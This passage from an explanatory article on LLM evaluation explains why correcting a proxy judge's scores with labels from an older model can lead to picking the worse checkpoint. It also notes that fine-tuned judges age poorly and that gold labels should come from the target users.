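| Proxy score | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Corrected with the older model's labels | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Corrected with the checkpoint's own labels | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Correcting with the older labels subtracts 0.08 from both scores. This can't change the ranking, so the developer picks the worse checkpoint. The standard error doesn't reflect this mistake, because it measures only how precisely the labels estimate the proxy's bias on the older model.

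Retraining the judge on old labels has a similar weakness. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that judges trained on responses from one generation of models often had difficulty judging responses from later, stronger models. Old labels are still useful for choosing which proxy to try first, since a proxy that fails on them is unlikely to do better on new responses.

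The labels also have to come from the people whose preferences matter. Dorner and colleagues point out that the proxy in these formulas can be any cheaper source of judgements, including people. A team that is building a model for physicians but has labels only from crowd workers could therefore use the crowd workers as the proxy and correct their scores with a smaller random sample of labels from physicians.
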